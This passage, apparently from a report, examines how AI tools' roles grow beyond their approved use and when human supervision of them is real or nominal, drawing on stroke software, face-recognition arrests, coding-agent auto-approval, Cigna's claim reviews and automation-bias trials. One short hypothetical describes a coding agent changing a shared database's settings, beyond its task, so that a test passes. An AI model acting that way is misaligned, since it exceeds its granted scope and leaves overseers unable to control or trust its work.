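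The pressure on the team comes mostly from a lack of time. According to the review, patients with such a blockage lose 11% of their likelihood of a good outcome for every half-hour of delay. A neurologist may have an alert on her phone but no radiologist's report yet, and she knows that time is passing. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that any over-reliance may come from a team trying to do the right thing for the patient under tight time constraints.

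Good evidence supports the software in its approved role. *Artificial Intelligence for Computer-Aided Detection in Endovascular Interventions*, a 2026 review, cites a cluster-randomised trial (one that randomises groups rather than individual patients) in which AI detection of blockages was associated with shorter treatment delays. The review suggests that part of the benefit comes from notifying the team sooner and coordinating its work. It is hard to keep the software within its approved role because hospitals buy it so that staff will act on its alerts. Staff are meant to call in the surgical team on the strength of an alert, but the same trust in the software can lead them to send a patient home because no alert came, which is not an intended use.

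The letter offers little evidence that users had actually enlarged the software's role. The FDA refers to "information from real-world use" and says that providers "may not be aware" of the intended purpose, but it gives no number of hospitals or patients and describes no case. A study by Kunst and colleagues of how such software performs in practice, which people sometimes connect with the letter, appeared in May 2023, a year after the letter, and the FDA added it in an update that July. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*, the agency had funded the study and took it to suggest that providers might not know what the devices were for. The FDA's update, however, describes it as an assessment of the devices' clinical performance. Such a study can show that relying on the software would be risky, but finding out how many teams rely on it requires studying the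 teams themselves.

Evidence of a tool's job growing in this way is likely to be thin, because the change is mostly in what the staff assume, while the product, its label and the hospital's policy stay the same. The software's log shows when it sent an alert, and the radiologist's report shows when somebody read the scan. A hospital could compare these times with when the team decided on treatment. If the team repeatedly decided before anyone had read the scan, that would be a strong sign that the tool's role had grown.

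### Face-recognition matches that led straight to arrests

Some tools keep a narrow job only because the organisation puts a separate step between the output and the decision. Police face recognition is the best-known example of a tool's job growing when that step is missing.

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, with a database of police photographs or driving licences, and returns the faces it scores as most similar. American police departments commonly call the result an investigative lead. A detective may investigate a person on the list, but needs other evidence before making an arrest, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or stolen goods in the person's possession. If the detective makes an arrest without that evidence, the software in effect selects whom to arrest, although its output has not changed.

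Robert Williams's case, which Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2020, shows how that can happen even when an investigation appears to have a second step. Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018. A search by the Michigan State Police produced an old driving licence photo of Williams, with a written warning that it was a lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective put the photo into a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She picked Williams, though she had watched only the camera footage and had not seen the theft itself. Officers arrested him outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about thirty hours for a crime he had not committed.

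The witness's choice of the same man was hardly independent of the software's, though the detective probably saw it as confirmation. The software searches millions of photos for people who resemble the one in the picture, so an innocent person it returns will usually look a good deal like the culprit. The other five people in the line-up were not selected that way. A witness who then picks the closest likeness is repeating the software's comparison, and the line-up adds much less than it seems to. A busy department has little incentive to notice this, because the procedure is quick, familiar and, on paper, complete.

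In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Face-recognition software had matched her to the crime, and the victim then identified her from a set of photos. By then the department had a written policy that limited the software's official role to producing leads, but in practice the match was decisive.

*Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, examined 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules. The newspaper counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match.

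Neither number measures how often these arrests happen. Fifteen of 23 departments had made at least one arrest without independent evidence, but each could have made one or many. The country has thousands of police departments, and those that keep good records may be more careful than the rest, or may use the software more. An arrest made without independent evidence may also be of the right person. The eight wrongful arrests are the ones that became public, usually because the person had a solid alibi and later a lawyer. Someone who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge without learning that software had picked him would not appear in the count. However, police have run a great many searches, and eight known errors by early 2025 would be a small number among them.

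Evidence of this practice is in police files, where it is hard for outsiders to find. Police may write that investigators "identified" a suspect without explaining how. The order of events in a file can reveal the practice if a match is followed by a line-up and then a warrant, with no other steps in between.

Reforms have focused on the missing check between a face-recognition match and an arrest. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone solely on a face-recognition result, or solely on a line-up that directly followed one. It also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and to review the cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 prevents a match from being the only basis for probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. Detroit's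 line-up rule is the most instructive of these reforms because a general rule that a match is only a lead already existed and had not protected Woodruff. Officers could satisfy that rule with a line-up that did not test the match.

### Coding agents and the approval prompt

The supervisor of an AI agent can enlarge its role by changing a setting. A coding agent reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. By default, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, requires the programmer to approve each action, but she can switch on automatic approval.

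Approving everything by hand soon becomes tedious. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Someone who has approved the same harmless command two hundred times may well be right to think that approving it again will add nothing. But automatic approval also covers unusual commands, such as one that deletes a folder.

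Anthropic published data on this in February 2026. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a third-party summary of the study. Anthropic describes the shift as gradual and interprets it as a steady accumulation of trust, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic also suggests that, because everyone starts with manual approval, part of the increase may come from users learning how to give the product the independence they had wanted all along.

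Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but they also supervise the agent by interrupting it, which they do more often than beginners. In the same data, users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. On the ten-level scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, experienced users have moved from approving each action to vetoing some of them.

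This could be an improvement. A programmer who no longer has to click through trivial requests can watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong, and experience should help her recognise when that happens. But interruptions may also rise because experienced users set the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. The Decoder notes in its heading that experienced users don't intervene *much* more often, and even they leave about 91% of turns alone. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know how many of the agent's errors each group caught, which an interruption rate doesn't measure.

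The difference between new and experienced users may also reflect who keeps using the agent. People who distrust it may quit long before their 750th session, and those who remain may have trusted it from the start. The averages could then rise even if no individual ever changed a setting. The company that sells the product also produced the data, although it would not obviously have wanted to find that users hand over control.

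The jc-aiwiki summary reports that the agent's independence grew in its longest turns. Turns at the 99.9th percentile went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. So the agent was mostly doing short jobs that a person could follow. In a rare long run, though, it can make many decisions before anyone looks, such as which part of a program to rewrite, which outside software to install and when to call the job finished.

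Whether automatic approval amounts to task creep depends on who the user is. A freelance programmer is both the supervising person and the deploying organisation, so when she turns it on, she makes a new decision to allow the agent a larger role. If a bank requires a person to approve every change, an employee who turns it on alters the agent's role without the bank's knowledge. The bank could find out by checking the settings and logs, which record exactly when approval stopped, so this change is probably easier to audit than any other way a role grows.

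An agent can also exceed its assigned scope on its own, without a new feature, a changed setting or a human decision to loosen its limits. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix one failing test, and it also changes the settings of a database that her colleagues share, because the test won't pass otherwise. The agent may take such a step to finish its task, without anyone having judged the step reasonable. The organisation will have a record of these unauthorised actions only if it logged what the agent did.

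### How common creep is

These cases show that narrow roles can grow in several ways, but not how often it happens. To measure that, someone would have to list a set of tools when they are bought, record what each is for, and return a few years later to see what each is doing. The TGA's review comes closest, with 12 products and a definite result, but it examined the products only once and did not include visits to the clinics that use them.

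The other cases came to light because something had gone wrong or a regulator was worried. Newspapers don't report on a detective who receives a match, checks the man's alibi and rules him out, so these cases make creep look more common than it is. But some creep also goes unnoticed. If a stroke team quietly stops waiting for the radiologist, there is nothing to find until a patient is harmed, and perhaps not even then. I see no way to tell from the cases alone which bias is larger.

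Some tools are given larger roles openly. Breast screening in Sweden traditionally relied on two radiologists to read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues reported in The Lancet Oncology in 2023, software scored the images of women in the AI group for risk, and for most of these women the score meant one reader instead of two. The software thus took on a real judgement task, since its score determined how much human attention a woman's images received. The researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to the new method or the old one, and found that the new method detected at least as many cancers with 44% less reading. This large expansion of the software's role was not task creep, because the researchers had obtained permission to test it.

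Other roles seem to stay narrow. Two of the 12 Australian scribes were unlikely to be medical devices, even though they competed with products that offered much more. More recently, Canberra's public health service has chosen a scribe called MedTalk AI for its emergency departments, specialist clinics, primary care and allied health. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that the product drafts notes, referral letters and care plans, that clinicians approve each note before it enters the record, and that it does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment.

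That report dates from November 2026, when the role was new, and nearly every new role is narrow. The care plans deserve the closest attention because they set out what should happen to the patient next. Drafting one is a technical task only as long as the clinician has already said what should happen.

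## When supervision is real and when it is nominal

A clinician who approves an AI-drafted care plan may have compared it with what she knows of the patient, or she may have clicked a button without checking it. The hospital's records will probably look the same either way. To distinguish real supervision from nominal supervision, we need to know what a supervisor needs for her approval to make a difference, and how an outsider could check that she has it.

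### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor does this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that someone can disregard its recommendation.
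- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her own intervention would do. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
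- Fitting intentions mean that she wants to do the job properly. A racist who supervises university admissions could have the other three and use them to push down applicants of colour.

A supervisor does not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections that nobody acts on. Options that few employees would want to take, such as halting a whole production line, are still real if they work.

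Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a second list, which the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta drew up for claims under Spanish and French law. It requires the supervisor to have access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene.

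The two lists overlap a good deal. Power to intervene is close to causal power, and information and understanding together make up most of epistemic access. Separating information from understanding is useful because a neurologist may have the brain scan and the software's alert in front of her without knowing that the maker never tested the software on smaller arteries.

The possibility of contradiction has no exact counterpart in the list by Sterz and colleagues. It seems to concern whether a supervisor can disagree in practice, even if the software has a working "reject" button. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a supervisor who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass because she can't think of a good explanation. The pressure can be much cruder. In the lawsuit over naviHealth's care predictions, for example, the plaintiffs allege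 that the company disciplined staff who departed from the predictions.

Silva Urdaneta's list describes the supervisor's capacity to control the process and leaves out self-control and intentions. Silva Urdaneta asks separately whether the supervisor used that capacity. This approach suits a court, which can examine a screen, a rota or a set of permissions more easily than a state of mind. Silva Urdaneta also treats traceability, meaning records of what happened, as evidence of control and not as a condition of it. A doctor who checks every note carefully without recording it is a real supervisor, but she may have trouble proving it.

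The longer view of Sterz and colleagues is more useful for preventing harm, because patients gain nothing from a capacity that nobody uses. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting, and they leave open where the threshold should be.

### The supervisor who could not check and the one who did not

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it. In their view, an effective supervisor has this responsibility and also has fitting intentions. They warn against applying the definition directly to law, because legal definitions of responsibility vary so much.

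Supervision can therefore be nominal for two different reasons. A supervisor may have the time, information and authority to check but neglect to do so, or she may lack one of these and be unable to check properly even if she wants to. Gaube and colleagues say that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

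Real and nominal supervisors both leave a record of quick approvals, so an investigator can't tell them apart from the approval log alone. She has to find out what working conditions the organisation set, such as how many cases it assigned, whether the source material was on the screen, and what happened to the last person who objected.

Supervisors may not be reliable witnesses. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings seem fair in people who really had no choice. But a supervisor who had a choice has a motive to remember having none, so her account needs support from the rota and the logs.

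Many supervisors are somewhere between real and nominal supervision. When a tool works reliably for months, a busy supervisor can rationally turn her attention to other tasks, and Sterz and colleagues note that this can develop into "learned carelessness". By the end of the year she may no longer remember how to look up the source record. It is then hard to say whether she could have checked, and the answer depends partly on whether her employer noticed the habit and did anything about it. Responsibility can also be shared, since Sterz and colleagues allow that a supervisor and a deploying organisation can both meet the conditions for the same risk.

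### What the design lets a supervisor change

Sometimes the design of the software limits what a supervisor could have done. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes such designs using the oracle machine, a model from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source, and continue with whatever answer it gets. In the paper's version, the source is a person, whose answers may be wrong or inconsistent.

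A question to the supervising person is a "real query" if the answer can change the set of possible outputs when the program continues. If an AI scribe asks the doctor to rate the draft and then files the same note whatever she answers, the request is not a real query. Giving her the option to stop the program doesn't make it one.

Chiodo and colleagues use the number of real queries to distinguish three arrangements, with a car's route planner as their example:

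- In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. The planner presents one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, which means that the input fixes the output and the person has no effect on it.
- In endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query and then halts, with the person's answer as its output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
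- In involved interaction, the program makes more than one real query, possibly without a fixed limit. The driver and the planner work out the departure time, the number of stops and the type of route between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

By these definitions, a doctor who can only accept or discard a scribe's draft is doing trivial monitoring. If she can rewrite the draft before it enters the record, her role is endpoint action.

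"Trivial" here describes the computation, and such supervision isn't always nominal. The worker with the stop button can't change how the robot moves, but pressing the button may save someone's arm, and Chiodo and colleagues agree that being able to halt a process is crucial for safety. The power to stop is enough when stopping is safe. It is much less useful to a doctor who rejects software's reading of a scan, because the patient still needs a diagnosis.

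The model describes only what the person's answer *could* change, so an arrangement in which a doctor approves every draft unread is still endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues are aware that people differ from oracles in other ways too. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions contain the same information as one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, so a designer could in theory replace the questions with the list, but no driver could use it.

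Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query gives the person some insight into what the program is doing, and the person's answers divide one large black box into several smaller ones. However, they find that this interaction brings what they call an unavoidable trade-off between explaining an outcome and attributing responsibility for it.

Suppose a doctor picks one of three discharge summaries drafted by a tool. Everyone knows who chose, but nobody can see how the tool arrived at the three. Now suppose the tool first asks her fifteen questions, such as whether an old fainting episode still matters, and writes one summary from her answers. The log shows much more about how the summary was produced. But if an important finding is missing, the cause could be her fourth answer, the tool's reading of that answer, or how it worded the eleventh question. Chiodo and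 colleagues point out that even complete records may not show how much each answer contributed.

"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. If the software always gives the same output for the same answers, an investigator can rerun it with the fourth answer changed and see whether the finding appears. This works less well for a language model, which may write a different summary each time. Counting easy attribution as an advantage is also a problem. A single decision at the end makes it easy to find the person who approved the output, but she may have had no way to judge it, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making her a scapegoat.

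Asking the supervisor more questions doesn't guarantee more supervision. The questions can tire the supervisor, and Chiodo and colleagues note that many small interactions can hide how little each one changes the output.

### How many cases one person can check

A supervisor with a well-designed tool still needs time to use it. Suppose she has six hours a day to check 300 cases, or 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can check only 60 cases, or 20%. Checking all 300 would take 30 hours, so the organisation would need five people instead of one.

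Even if she spends only ten seconds on each easy case to save time for the hard ones, she can properly check about 53 cases and only glance at the other 247.

The result depends on which cases she checks. If the tool makes a mistake in 2% of cases, the day's work contains about six mistakes. If she checks 60 cases chosen at random, she will see about one of them. If she can pick out the doubtful cases, she may see four or five. Sterz and colleagues mention software that preselects outputs for review as one way to improve a supervisor's epistemic access. This can work very well, but the software then determines which cases no one looks at, so someone has to check a sample of those too.

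The six-minute figure is the weak point of the calculation, because an employer will say that two minutes are enough. The simplest way to settle this is to time several experienced people as they check cases whose right answers are known, but not to them, and see how fast they can work before they start to miss things. Without this measurement, the organisation is only guessing that the supervisor can do the job.

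The calculation can show that a supervisor could not have checked everything, however diligent she was. It can't show that she checked anything, since a person with ten cases a day may still approve all of them unread.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most striking reported review time comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which the company covers it. Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims, then signed off the rejections.

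Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) report in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors didn't see patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. ProPublica, which published the investigation, later explained that the 1.2-second average came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked.

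At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take all the doctors combined 100 hours over two months, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. One medical director rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at the average speed.

Average time per case can mislead when people approve cases in batches. A doctor who studies a list of 50 similar claims for a minute and then rejects them all also averages 1.2 seconds per claim. If the claims are identical in every way that matters, that minute may be enough. An average that low means most patients didn't get an individual look, but the doctor may still have thought about the claims as a group.

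Cigna disputes the reporting. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, the company calls the allegation about 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic claim information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. Cigna says that coverage policies based on published research made this efficient, and that the directors could reverse a denial on appeal if they received information that justified the treatment. Cigna (2023) had described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits that it has used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

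Cigna's best argument is that there was little to check. If its policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a clerk could see the mismatch in a second or two. The people who wrote the policy had already made the medical judgement, with more time to consider it. This is a reasonable way to run a large insurer, but it makes the doctor's signature hard to explain. Either the individual case needed a doctor's judgement, which she had no time or records to exercise, or it didn't, and her approval added nothing.

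Nick van Terheyden's case shows what a comparison of codes can miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because he had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, calling it medically unnecessary in a letter signed by a medical director. If Rucker and colleagues are right about what the directors saw, the director had causal power, since she could presumably have refused to sign, but almost no epistemic access.

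Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) considers health plans that promise a decision by a medical director. The judge found that the plain language of the plan conflicts with Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he had to accept the patients' factual allegations as true at that stage, so he did not decide how Cigna's doctors actually worked. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through Cigna's PxDx algorithm.

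By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The documents should eventually show what the doctors had on their screens and for how long, which matters more than the average.

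### VioGén and the override rate

When there are no records of review time, people often judge supervision by the override rate, the share of outputs that supervisors change or reject. A well-known example concerns VioGén, the system that Spanish police use to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer completes a questionnaire, the software calculates a risk level, and that level guides how much protection the woman receives. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

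The 95% suggests that officers may be rubber-stamping the scores, but it could also reflect good work by both the software and the police, since officers should leave most scores alone if most are right. The officer is also better placed than Cigna's doctors reportedly were, because she has usually spoken to the victim and may have noticed something that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

The officer's causal power is limited, though, because officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it. The 95% may therefore include cases in which an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. Because police protection is scarce, an unnecessary "high" rating for one woman can mean less protection for another.

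The override rate by itself is weak evidence of whether supervision is real. Suppose a tool makes a mistake in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches 60% of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 20 wrong and she corrects 12, so she correctly overrides 1.2% of the outputs and leaves almost 99% unchanged. Even a perfect supervisor would change only 2%.

The same 1.2% can also come from a much worse arrangement or a better one:

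| Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Correct overrides per 1,000 cases | Errors missed per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| 2% | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| 10% | 12% | 12 | 88 |

Real override rates also include changes that introduce errors. If the supervisor in the middle row wrongly changes 1% of the tool's 980 correct outputs, she adds about 10 overrides to her 12 good ones. This nearly doubles her override rate and makes her look more independent, even though her work has become worse.

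The override rate is more informative if we know how often the tool is wrong. The share of errors a supervisor has caught is at most her override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If a tool errs in 2% of cases and she changes its output in 0.2%, she has caught at most a tenth of its mistakes. If VioGén gave the wrong risk level in 20% of cases, officers who changed the level in 5% corrected at most a quarter of the errors.

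But it is very hard to say how often a risk score is wrong. A woman with a low score who suffers no further violence may have been in danger and lucky. If a woman has a high score and nothing happens to her, police protection may be the reason. So the 95% figure is a good reason to investigate how officers use VioGén, but weak evidence about whether they supervise it.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

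A more direct method is to place known mistakes among real cases and count how many the supervisor catches. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. A hospital could add a wrong allergy to some of a scribe's drafts or remove a diagnosis from them, as long as someone corrects every planted error the supervisor missed before it can reach a patient.

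Suppose the hospital seeds 50 errors and its doctors catch 30, or 60%. With only 50 errors, chance could have shifted this rate considerably. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50, or about 0.07. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 46% to 74%. The hospital can be fairly confident that its doctors miss at least a quarter of such errors, but not that they catch more than half. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

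The hospital could try to learn the same thing from the tool's natural mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, somebody would have to check about 2,500 cases thoroughly to find 50 mistakes. Seeding mistakes takes much less work because the hospital already knows where they are.

The seeded errors have to resemble the real ones. Doctors will notice a pregnancy test in a man's note far more often than a dose changed from 15 milligrams to 50, so a test made up of obvious errors will overstate how well they review. If one careful doctor finds 20 of the 30 errors, the average is a poor guide to her colleagues' performance, and the interval is too narrow because it treats each error as an independent trial. Doctors who know that a test is under way may read more closely until it ends, and making errors more common can itself affect their attention. The hospital should also count false alarms, because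 a doctor who rejected every draft would otherwise score 100%.

If doctors catch 60% of the errors in a test, the hospital could investigate why they missed the rest by repeating the test with the same doctors, new errors and no time limit. If they now catch 90%, they had the knowledge and the will to find the mistakes but not enough time on their normal schedule. If the rate stays near 60%, more time won't solve the problem, and the hospital should find out whether the doctors can see the source material, know what kinds of mistakes the tool makes, and are trying to find them.

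## Why supervisors miss the tool's errors

Doctors who have enough time, the source record and the authority to correct a draft can still miss many of its errors. Automation researchers have long expected this. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who monitor automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator the hardest part, which is to notice when something has gone wrong and take over. Doing that well requires skill that comes from doing the job every day, but the machine now does the job. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

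Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment, but later experiments have tested several ways a supervisor can fail. She may accept the tool's answer over her own evidence, stop looking closely because errors are rare, stay too close to an answer she saw first, or lose the skill to judge the work at all.

### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested automation bias in 44 physicians. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

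Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three patients. ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

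Three graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

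These averages cover all six patients, but only three of the recommendations were wrong. If both groups did equally well on the other three patients, the physicians given faulty advice still named the right diagnosis for about 62% of the patients whose recommendations were wrong. So they often resisted the bad advice or never looked at it.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that did compare the two, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below their baseline. The review also says that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

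Experts also take shortcuts when supervising AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an AI agent would follow its stated plan and that its code was correct if it passed the tests.

The problem is also older than language models. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes mammography research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the system's mistake. Because a language model can give plausible advice on almost anything, supervisors now face this problem in many more tasks.

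### When errors are rare

In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong, an error rate no hospital would knowingly tolerate. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, its supervisor sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, and careful checking almost never finds an error.

The clearest evidence that people miss things because they are rare comes from an older experiment without AI. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The difficulty of the images can't explain the difference, though the radiologists may also have concentrated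 harder in the special session. The experiment tested rare cancers rather than rare tool errors, so applying its result to supervisors of AI is an inference.

If the inference is right, improving a tool partly undermines its supervision. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its supervisor misses 12% of them, so 12 get through. The maker then reduces the errors to 20, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, misses 30%, so 6 get through. Patients are still better off. But the supervisor now stops only 14 errors instead of 88, so an organisation that describes her as the main safeguard is getting much less protection from her than before.

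Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals can't depend on clinicians' watchfulness to keep AI safe, and suggest designs that would support that watchfulness. Sudden faults are the hardest to catch, because after months of good results the supervisor expects another.

### The heart-sound trial

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to make the supervisor commit to her own answer first. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", the use of techniques that make people think before they accept advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it with a tool that got steadily worse.

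The trial had 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, saw a visual display of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI tool gave a recommendation for every recording. According to the participants' instructions, the tool had reached 96% accuracy in validation.

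The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. They also paired each sound in the last ten with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Twenty-four participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other 24 listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

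Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the tool, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have overruled some correct recommendations. In the later blocks they did better than the tool, so they must have caught some of its errors. But they did worse than people working alone, based on the first answers of the group that judged first. The accuracy of those answers did not change significantly as the tool got worse.

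Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy in that block equals the share of errors they caught. Guessing at random would catch half, since there were only two possible answers. Participants who saw the recommendation first caught 65%, and those who judged first caught 52%, so forming a view first did not help and may have hurt.

Few participants noticed that the tool had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 reported it, and only 18 did when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. Average trust fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

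Answering before seeing the tool's recommendation protects a doctor from a bad one only if she then stands by her answer. Participants who judged first lost confidence in their own answers, even though their accuracy hadn't changed. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

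When a supervisor disagrees with the tool, it can be rational for her to doubt her own judgment. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the tool is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either she is wrong and the tool is right, with a probability of 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192, or the reverse is true, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032. The odds are six to one in the tool's favour, so she should give way. Her reasoning is sound, but the tool is no longer right 96% of the time.

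She could discover this from how often she and the tool disagree. They should disagree in about 22% of cases if the tool works, and in 80% if it is always wrong. A doctor who considers one patient at a time can easily overlook the change, but a hospital that logs her first answers next to the tool's could see it within days. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and makers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect malfunctions. Asking doctors to judge first may therefore help more with monitoring the tool than with improving individual decisions.

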